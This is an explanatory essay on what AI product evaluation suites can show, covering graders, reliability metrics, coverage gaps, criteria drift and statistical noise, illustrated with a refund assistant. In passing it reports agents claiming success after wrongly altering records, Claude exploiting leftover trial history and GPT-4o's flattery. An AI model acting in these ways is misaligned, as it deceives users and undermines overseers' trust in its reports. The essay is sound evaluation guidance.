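# What evaluations can show about an AI product: detecting change, comparing versions and judging whether it is good

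## What is an evaluation suite, and what is it asked to show?

An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of test tasks, with rules for scoring the results, that a team runs against an AI product such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a customer-service agent. Teams frequently change these products, for example by switching to a newer language model or adding a sentence to the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and either change can alter behaviour the team wasn't checking. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes this problem in Lucy, an assistant for real-estate agents. Each fix led to a new failure elsewhere, the prompt grew longer to cover the exceptions, and the developers had little beyond casual impressions to judge the product by.

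Software engineers rerun tests after every edit. This is harder with AI products because the same request can produce a different answer each time, and many requests have no single right answer. Much of an evaluation suite is designed to handle these two problems.

### The parts of a suite

In an invented example, an online shop has an assistant that handles refund requests. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act, in this case by looking up orders and issuing refunds. The shop tests it on 200 conversations with simulated customers. Each conversation is a task, with an input (what the customer wants, which order it concerns, what the refund policy allows) and a rule for what counts as success (say, one refund of $54 to the original card and no other change to the records). One attempt at a task is a trial.

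The transcript of a trial is the full record of messages and tool calls. The outcome is the state in which the trial leaves the shop's records. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that tells a customer the flight is booked. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found that agents could report success after changing the records wrongly. On their benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, agents made wrong changes to the records in about a tenth of failed trials, averaged over 14 models.

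An agent can also reach the correct result while breaking the rules. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, scored simulated retail and airline service mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. They noted that an agent could process a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy but leaves the correct records. Transcripts also show what kind of failure lies behind a score, which pass rates cannot. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to guidance from the US standards institute, describes an audit of τ-bench transcripts in which wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation for every model.

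Two pieces of software around the model are both called harnesses. The agent harness, which is part of the product, passes the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The evaluation harness, which is part of the suite, sets up each task, runs the trials, stores the transcripts and adds up the scores. A score therefore describes the model and agent harness together, and the same model may score differently in a different agent harness. The evaluation harness must also give each trial a clean start. In some internal tests, Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier trials, which the harness had left in place. In the shop's suite, a refund left over from one trial could make the next one pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

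### Three kinds of grader

A grader decides whether a trial succeeded. It may be program code, a language model or a person.

Code is the natural choice for checking the shop's records, since a few lines can confirm that exactly one refund exists and that the amount is right. Such a check is fast and gives the same result every time, but it rejects good answers in a form its author did not foresee. When Anthropic first ran its model Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, the model scored 42%, partly because a grader expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. The score was 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some faulty tasks and used a less restrictive agent harness.

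Code is little help in judging whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly, so teams give a second language model a rubric, which is a written description of what a good answer contains, and have it read the transcript. A model grader can handle free wording, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and may not match a knowledgeable person's, so somebody has to check them. Husain did this with a spreadsheet. A colleague judged 25 to 50 answers at a time, and Husain compared those verdicts with the model's and rewrote the grader's prompt until the two mostly agreed. He warns against relying on the raw agreement rate when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are bad, a grader that approves every answer agrees with the human 95% of the time without catching any of the bad ones.

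Teams use human grades as the standard for checking model graders, but human graders are too slow and expensive for a suite that runs after every edit.

Most agent suites mix the three. Anthropic describes a task in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that it paid no more than $100, while a model judges whether the reply showed empathy and explained the resolution. The team can then combine the results by requiring every check to pass, or by weighting the checks and setting a minimum total. Switching methods changes the score even though the product stays the same. The shop in the example passes a conversation only if every check passes.

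### What suites are for, and what else teams use

Teams keep suites for two purposes. A capability suite holds tasks the product often fails, which leaves room to measure improvement. A regression suite holds tasks the product already passes, and the team reruns it after each change to check for regressions, which are things the product used to do well and now does worse. A pass rate of 60% is unremarkable on a capability suite but alarming on a regression suite, where Anthropic expects nearly 100%. Tasks can move from one suite to the other. For example, once a product has learned to handle a difficult kind of refund, the team can add the conversations that tested for it to the regression suite to check that the product keeps the skill.

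All of this is offline evaluation, meaning testing without real users. The tests are repeatable and failures don't harm customers, but someone has to imagine what customers will ask. Production monitoring tracks the live product. It catches requests nobody anticipated, but only after problems have reached users, and live conversations don't come with correct answers to compare against. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns users to different versions and compares what they do, such as whether they finish the task or come back. This takes days or weeks, enough traffic, and a version the team is willing to put in front of customers. Husain bases the frequency of each kind of evaluation on its cost, with cheap code checks on every change to the software, human and model grading on a regular schedule, and A/B tests only after significant changes to the product.

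### One trial or several

Because outputs vary, a single trial per task can mislead. Two common measures summarize results over several trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials, then over three independent trials it has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time.

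According to Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, the older measure suits work like programming, where tests can pick out the one good solution among several attempts. A customer asking for a refund gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same problem should get the same treatment. For that kind of product they proposed the stricter measure. To estimate either one, a team runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and asks what share of all possible groups of k trials meets the condition:

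pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and the final figure is the average over all tasks. For a task with 15 successes in 20 trials, there are 1,140 possible groups of three. All three trials succeeded in 455 of these groups, so pass^3 is 40%. At least one trial succeeded in all but 10 of them, so pass@3 is 99%.

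Raising the average success rate to the power k gives pass^k only if the trials are independent, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, and every task is equally hard. These conditions seldom hold. Imagine an agent that always succeeds on 150 of 200 tasks and always fails on the other 50. Its average is also 75%, and so are its pass@3 and pass^3, because repeating a task never changes the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against reporting only the average because it doesn't distinguish an agent that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the product, because they can work through 50 known failures, or at least hand those requests to a human.

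Real agents fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times:

| Model | Average success per trial | All 20 trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 solved nearly half of the tasks on every attempt. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks it almost never gets wrong. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. The two models' average success rates differ by 15 points, but the share of tasks they solved every time differs by about 37 points, which is the more relevant gap for a business that needs the same result each time.

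### Four claims that a score is used to support

The shop now has two versions of its refund assistant. Version A is in use and version B is the proposed replacement. Each makes one trial at each of the 200 conversations. A passes 170 (85%) and B passes 178 (89%). Task by task, the results are:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 164 | 6 | 170 |
| A fails | 14 | 16 | 30 |
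| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

The two versions had different results on 20 tasks, which are called flips. Of these, 14 favoured B and 6 favoured the other version, which gives B its lead of eight. People use figures like these to support four claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

The least demanding claim is that the product changed. OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025) gives the example of a small program that condenses a list of phone notifications into one line. The team runs it on ten lists, and a model grader checks that each summary is concise. Then a developer deliberately changes the prompt to tell the model to write more than necessary, and runs the same ten lists with the same grader. The score drops sharply, so the team knows before release that something has gone wrong. This inference depends on keeping the test constant. The International Network for Advanced AI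 Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that cooperate on AI testing, recommends in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every version, because otherwise a difference in the scores may come from the grading.

Saying that version B beats version A on these tasks goes further than saying that they differ, because it requires comparing gains with losses. B is ahead by eight conversations in the shop's results, but that lead may be chance. The claim also covers only these tasks. *New Report*, from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and each needs its own calculation. A shop that wants to know how a version will handle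 next month's refund requests is asking about generalized accuracy.

A third claim is that the product meets a stated threshold. If the shop's rule is to release nothing that passes fewer than 88% of the conversations, B meets the threshold and A does not. But the 200 conversations cannot justify the choice of 88%. Husain calls the acceptable pass rate a product decision, which depends on the failures a company is willing to tolerate. It also depends on supervision. Princeton University researchers observe that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be suitable when a person reviews its work and inadequate when it acts alone. A pass rate also counts all failures alike. B's 22 failures might be polite refusals that a human colleague could fix in a minute, or they might include a payment to the wrong person.

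People usually care most about the claim that the product is good for its users. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that tests of this kind "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", and the shop's table is not enough to establish this claim. None of the 200 customers is real. To conclude from 178 passes that real customers would be satisfied, the shop would need reasons to think that the test conversations resemble real ones and that its graders reward what customers value.

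## Why does a suite measure only what its designers described?

Someone at the shop wrote each of the 200 test conversations and each rule for passing them. If the refund assistant is good or bad in a way the writers left out, the score doesn't change. A quality can be lost at any of four steps between someone's idea of a good assistant and the final score. For example, suppose a customer paid for a $54 order with $30 on a credit card and $24 on a gift card. A good assistant refunds each amount to the card it came from.

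1. Nobody thinks of it. The team pictures customers who pay by credit card, and the question of gift cards never comes up.
2. No task exercises it. The refund policy has a paragraph on gift cards, but in all 200 conversations the customer paid by credit card.
3. No grader checks it. One conversation does involve a gift card, but the code only compares the total refunded with $54. An assistant that puts the whole sum on the credit card passes.
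4. The grader's rule misstates it. The team copies a rule from its other tasks, which demands exactly one refund, to the original card. An assistant that correctly returns $30 and $24 has made two refunds, so it fails.

A wrong rule does more harm than a missing one. If the suite has no gift-card task, or doesn't check where the money went, an assistant that handles gift cards well scores the same as one that doesn't. Under the copied rule, the better assistant scores lower. If version B split refunds and version A did not, the shop's table would show a change from pass to fail, and the team might investigate an improvement as a regression.

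The team would also find these faults in different ways. They would find a missing task by comparing the refund policy with the list of tasks, paragraph by paragraph. They could find a missing check by reading transcripts of passed trials, and a wrong rule by reading transcripts of failed ones. If nobody had thought of a quality, nothing in the suite would show that it was missing.

### Two older arguments from software testing

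Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all on a computer of the time would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs, and they cannot extend the result to the rest without knowing something about how the circuit works.

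The shop has a harder problem than the circuit's testers. Customers can type anything, and the assistant may answer the same message differently tomorrow, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again on the same input. Dijkstra wanted programmers to structure their code so that they could reason about its correctness, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, which makes it hard to reason about in that way.

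The shop can accept an assistant with a few faults, and it could estimate how many to expect from a random sample of real conversations. Its 200 conversations can't provide that estimate because people made them up, and the gift-card customer is missing because of who wrote them.

Dijkstra's point concerns the inputs, but testers also have to judge the outputs, and to call an answer wrong they have to know the right one. Software testers call whatever supplies that knowledge an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker, an American computer scientist, pointed out in 1982 that some programs have no practical oracle, since people often write a program precisely because they don't know the answer.

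The refund assistant has an oracle for the refund amount, which can be worked out from the order record and the policy. No record determines the correct way to explain a refusal, and storing one good explanation to compare against doesn't help much, because a different wording may be just as good. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, relate this to what earlier researchers called the "Key Problem", the lack of any automatic way to tell whether two model outputs mean the same thing. Using a model as the grader moves the difficulty to the rubric, which a person still has to write.

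### Tasks that nobody wrote

Anthropic describes a suite that tests whether Claude searches the web when a question calls for it. If the suite had included only questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, a model that searched for everything would have earned full marks. So the developers added questions that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests. Similarly, if every simulated customer at the shop deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everyone passes.

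A suite can miss a problem its designers know about if none of its tasks check for it. When OpenAI shipped the 2025 update that made GPT-4o overly flattering to users, its release checks included no specific test for flattery.

Missing tasks can hide improvements too. Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 on its existing tests, which gave the model one attempt at each coding problem. According to Anthropic, the model's gains were in longer and more complex tasks, and Qodo saw them after building new tests in which the model worked as an agent. This account comes from Anthropic, which sells the model, so it's weak evidence of how good Opus 4.5 was. It still illustrates how a suite that accurately measures performance on short problems can be useless for deciding whether to use a model on long ones.

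Public benchmarks have gaps of this kind on a much larger scale. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor sells evaluations and training data, so it profits if customers believe that existing tests leave a lot out. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in funding for this business in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

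Mercor had a language model match each benchmark prompt to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. On that rule:

| | Total in O*NET | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18,797 | 924 (5%) |
| Occupations with at least one covered task | 923 | 208 (23%) |

The benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They cover many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

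The 90% figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on another language model's estimates of how workers divide their time. Mercor also chose the 29 benchmarks itself, left out those on which leading models already score near the top, and capped the number for each group of occupations. It warns that any incomplete list lowers the coverage estimate by an amount that is hard to bound.

University researchers had found a similar imbalance in a larger collection of benchmarks. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks of 43 benchmarks and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its work is digital. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work domains in the researchers' classification. This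 looks far better than Mercor's figure, partly because a domain counted as covered if it had one matching example.

Mercor and Wang and colleagues explain the pattern differently. Mercor finds that benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks in occupations with a large total wage bill, and concludes that the field is starting with the biggest labour markets. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since designers favour work that is easy to specify and verify. Mercor capped the number of benchmarks per group, largely because software engineering and research tasks were so overrepresented, and the cap probably hides some of the pattern that Wang and colleagues saw. Of the two explanations, convenience is the one that also applies to a private suite. The shop's team can check a refund amount with a few lines of code, so it will tend to write tasks about amounts.

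A coverage map also cannot show gaps in work that its list omits. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports on a Stanford working paper that collected accounts of daily work from 132 people in six occupations. The accounts included 79 tasks that O*NET lacked, but missed about a quarter of the 118 tasks that O*NET listed for those jobs, so neither the experts' catalogue nor the workers' descriptions were complete.

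### Rules that fail good work and pass bad work

Whoever writes a grader has to guess in advance what forms success can take. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench customer-service tests, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to help the customer. The grader marked the trial as a failure. As Anthropic points out, the model's solution was better for the customer than the one the designers had in mind. An airline might still object, since it presumably wrote the policy for a reason. The designers had already decided which solution counted, and the failing grade doesn't show that their choice was open to dispute.

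Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in reproducing scientific results, rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. The rounding fault and the change of agent harness were two of the causes. Ambiguous instructions were another, as were tasks with random elements that made the expected result impossible to reproduce exactly. Anthropic gives only the combined effect, so its account doesn't show how many of the 53 points came from bad descriptions of success and how many from the harness.

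METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that several of its own tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instruction failed, and models that ignored the target did better. To guard against such faults, Anthropic suggests writing tasks so that two experts could judge an attempt independently and reach the same verdict. It also suggests giving each task a reference solution, a known good answer that the team runs through the graders. Running the reference solution would catch the shop's gift-card mistake immediately, because the team's own correct answer would fail, but it would not catch a rule that lets bad answers through.

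*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies what it calls silent failures, cases where code repaired by AI agents passed its tests but still had security weaknesses. Tests for a repair usually check that the program now does what it should. Someone has to write a separate test to check whether an attacker can make it do something else.

Even a well-written rule may have little influence on a model grader's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with written criteria. The researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion but kept each conversation and answer the same. A grader applying the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so in 17% of the pairs involving Google's Gemma model and 32% of those involving Meta's Llama. A small language model wrote the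 reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand only in a general way, so faulty rewrites may have caused some of the failures, but both rates are still far below 100%. The shop could test its own model grader in the same way, by reversing a criterion and checking whether the verdicts reverse too.

### Criteria drift

In the examples so far, the designers knew what they wanted but failed to get it into the suite. But Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want while they are grading.

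The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a product's outputs, has the user mark a sample of outputs good or bad, and then picks the code check or model grader that best agrees with those marks. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each used it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They had to evaluate a simple product that took a tweet, picked out up to three well-known people or things, and described each in a sentence.

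Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One of the two twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People have to grade outputs to find the criteria they need for grading.

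The study also shows how a rule can be misstated. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results. One meant that a tweet containing #Nike should not produce the entry "Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was removed. The tool gave both of them the same code, which looked for the # character. This worked for the second participant but not the first, and further grading couldn't help because all the candidate checks were based on the same misreading.

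In a separate comparison of EvalGen with a fully automatic system, having a person choose the criteria helped, but the checks still missed many bad outputs. The researchers graded 100 product descriptions themselves. EvalGen's four checks, based on human-chosen criteria, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On 84 summaries of doctor-patient calls, neither system caught more than a third of the bad outputs.

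Shankar and colleagues studied nine volunteers in one short session and recruited them through a Twitter post about the problem under study, so their results are weak evidence of how often drift happens. The participants' criteria might have settled after a few hours. The researchers doubt this because participants were adjusting their standards to the particular outputs they saw, so new outputs would lead to new adjustments. That argument is plausible, but the study was too short to test it.

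Interviews suggest that the behaviour is common outside the laboratory. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 12 began with informal trials of the product, or "vibe checks", and 14 described deriving criteria from such impressions, user sessions or discussions with experts. One kept a growing list of what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned it into written criteria. The researchers think teams need this stage and should not treat it as a bad habit to outgrow. But the result depends on whose impressions shape the evaluation. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that adapting both the prompts and the criteria to a particular user can change which of two models comes out ahead.

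Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how steady expert judgement is when the criteria are fixed. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea repeated in both. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The importance people attached to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so a grader can have stable priorities and still apply them unevenly. The study provides little evidence about how people discover new criteria, because everyone was given the same eight.

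They also show how a shift in grading can look like improvement. After they tuned an idea-selection system to the first round of ratings, its new picks scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale. But the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44 points in the meantime, and the gain disappeared once they subtracted each person's shift. The 0.44-point rise could itself be due to chance. Still, including an unchanged item in every round of grading is an easy way to notice when the graders' standards have shifted.

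The shop therefore can't finish describing quality before testing starts. Suppose a colleague grading replies decides at the 120th conversation that an apology without a date for the refund isn't good enough. She then has to regrade the first 119. If version B's replies gave her the idea, she has to regrade version A's as well. Otherwise the comparison mixes a change in the product with a change in her standards.

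### How far error analysis fills the gaps

Many practitioners would answer that designers don't have to foresee everything, because they can add tests to a good suite as they find new failures. In a method they call error analysis, someone reads transcripts, notes what went wrong in each, sorts the notes into kinds of failure, and writes tests for the kinds that matter. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures found in the bug tracker and the customer-support queue. Rechat, which makes the real-estate assistant Lucy, built up hundreds of checks and keeps revising them as users expose new faults. One check tests whether Lucy shows users the long internal code attached to each record, a fault few people would think to list in advance.

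This is a good answer to much of the problem. A single complaint about a gift card could give the shop the missing idea, a task to test it and a reason to look at the rule. The process can also be partly automated. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) derived new criteria by comparing pairs of answers while a model was being trained. These included providing evidence and not padding an answer with too many specifics, which the original human-written rubrics had not emphasised.

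But error analysis covers only the failures that somebody has seen. Husain suggests reading logs until you feel you aren't learning anything new. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* used a stricter rule, ending its search once two batches of 50 transcripts in a row had turned up no new kinds of failure. Suppose that one refund conversation in 200 goes wrong in a particular way. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would have around 50 such failures every month, but someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing none. Complaints help to find rare failures, but as Anthropic notes, they come from the few users who bother to write, lean towards severe problems, and seldom explain what went wrong.

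Somebody also has to recognise the failure. A transcript in which the assistant refunds $54 to a credit card and the customer says thank you looks like a success unless the reader can see how the customer paid. Husain recommends building a viewer that shows the transcript and the relevant records on one screen, which would help here. Even experts can disagree about whether a failure is real. Two raters in the study of code repairs independently judged whether 35 suspected failures were real, partly real or false alarms, and they agreed on 28. Developers and users can disagree as well. A researcher on a voice assistant for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which the assistant did something only loosely related to the request. The engineers called it a bug, but the user was delighted.

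Finally, the failures in the collection all come from versions that the shop has already run. They can be used to check whether version B repeats version A's mistakes. If B fails in a new way, such as promising refunds that the policy doesn't allow, no old complaint will cover it, so someone has to read a sample of B's transcripts, including ones that passed, to find it.

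## When does a difference between two versions' scores mean that one is better?

Version B of the refund assistant passed 178 of the shop's 200 conversations and version A passed 170, so B leads by 4 percentage points. Running the comparison again would give a somewhat different lead, because both versions vary their answers. A new set of 200 conversations would also give a different lead, because it would contain a different mix of easy and hard cases. The standard error of a lead is the typical size of these chance variations. A lead smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be luck.

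Experimental scientists have long calculated standard errors, but most published scores for language models still lacked them in 2024. Miller, who works at Anthropic, explained how to calculate them in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score then estimates what the model would get on the whole pool, with a margin of error. The shop's staff made up their 200 conversations, so the pool is conversations of the kind they would write. The margin of error doesn't account for the gift-card customers they never thought of.

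### Comparing the versions task by task

The simplest calculation combines the standard errors of the two scores. The score of a version that passes a share p of n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.52 points for A and 2.21 for B. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.52² + 2.21²), or about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the lead.

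But both versions had the same 200 conversations, and on 180 of them they got the same result. A hard conversation that defeats both versions lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task. Count a task as +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes and 0 otherwise. With b = 14 tasks of the first kind, c = 6 of the second and n = 200:

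mean difference = (b − c)/n = 8/200 = 0.04

variance = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.1 − 0.0016 = 0.0984

standard error = √(variance/n) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n ≈ 0.022

Pairing reduces the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.2 without extra trials. The shop would need about 460 conversations for each version to get the same precision from separate tests.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the lead, here from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. If the shop repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. The results are therefore compatible with B being 8 points better or no better at all.

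The interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough with only 20 flips, but an exact calculation is easy. If the versions were equally good, each flip would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 5.8%, and the chance of 14 or more tails is the same, so p = 0.115. This means that two equally good versions with 20 flips would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in nine. The result is not statistically significant by the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

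If one of the six flips against B had gone the other way, p would have been 0.041. The evidence would have been only slightly stronger, so the shop's decision shouldn't depend only on whether p is below 0.05. If B costs no more to run and its failures are no worse, the shop can reasonably switch to it, because the evidence still favors B. But the shop can't claim to have established an improvement.

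### How many tasks it takes to see a small change

If B really is 4 points better, the shop had only about a 44% chance of getting a significant result with a standard error of 2.2 points. This chance is called the power of a comparison, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For pass-or-fail tasks with one trial each, it comes down to:

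n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²)/δ²

Here f is the share of tasks that flip and δ is the true difference the team wants to detect, both as fractions. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If 10% of tasks flip, as in the shop's results, detecting a 1-point change takes 7.85 × 0.0999/0.0001, or about 7,800 tasks.

| True difference | 5% of tasks flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
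|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. In Miller's example, which uses made-up but realistic values, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. Few product teams will write that many conversations, and a team with 200 can reliably detect only large changes unless it reduces the noise another way.

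### Where the noise comes from

The 2.2 points combine two kinds of luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from the particular answers a model gave. Data noise exists even when models always give the same answers to the same questions. In Wang's example, one such model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The second will always score higher on those 100 questions, but it could easily score lower on a different 100.

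The shop can therefore ignore data noise in a claim about these particular 200 conversations, but not in one about next month's customers.

Running more trials of each task reduces only prediction noise. Miller gives an example in which the questions range evenly from impossible to certain. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. To reduce it further, the team needs more questions. Repeated answers don't count as extra questions, so running 200 conversations ten times each doesn't give the team 2,000 independent tasks.

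Miller had no measurements of how much averaging helps in practice. Wang, a researcher at Meta, supplied them by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually the larger part. This makes sense, since similar models tend to find the same questions hard, and pairing removes that shared difficulty. Wang estimated the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, between typical models that solve about half of them:

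| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, prediction noise made up at least four fifths of the variance in a typical paired comparison. If it made up a similar share for the shop's conversations, running each one ten times would reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to about 1.2, and a 4-point lead would then be convincing. This would take much less work than gaining the same precision by writing hundreds of new tasks. But Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, so the shop should measure how much of its own variance is prediction noise before relying on this estimate.

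Readers who see only two scores can use the ordinary standard error of one score to estimate the paired standard error of the difference. According to Wang, the two are about the same on many tests. For the shop, the estimate is 2.5 points, close to the 2.2 found by counting flips.

Prediction noise can be large for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two agent harnesses, with two settings each, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer could therefore see a 3-point improvement just from running the same agent twice.

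Turning the temperature down to 0 left the scores varying about as much as before. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words, so at 0 the model should always choose the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the computing still changed the outputs. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged. One run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

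Turning down the temperature can also change the product being tested. One of the models solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had already warned against lowering the temperature, partly because a model may then always pass or always fail a question it would otherwise get right half the time, which adds to the data noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation they saw, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures leave out data noise, so they apply only to finding out which agent is better at those 500 problems. A claim about software repair in general would need a wider margin.

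A third source of noise is tasks that resemble one another. Suppose the shop had written only 100 conversations and translated each into Spanish to make 200. If every conversation gave the same result in both languages, the 14 flips for B and 6 against it would amount to 7 and 3 on 100 independent tasks. The lead would still be 4 points, but the standard error would rise to 3.1 and p to 0.34. Miller found this effect in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gave. A team can correct for this by treating each passage, or each original conversation, as the unit when it calculates the standard error.

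### The computer as part of the test

The memory and processor time available to an agent that writes and runs programs can also change its score. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, compared six levels of these resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. The Claude model, agent harness and tasks stayed the same. The strictest level stopped a program as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allowance, and the most generous had no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level (p < 0.01).

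Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, since most of the agents that crashed had been heading for a wrong answer anyway. Above that level, crashes fell by only 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 because agents could now use methods that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing many software packages. With tight limits, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, whereas a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed.

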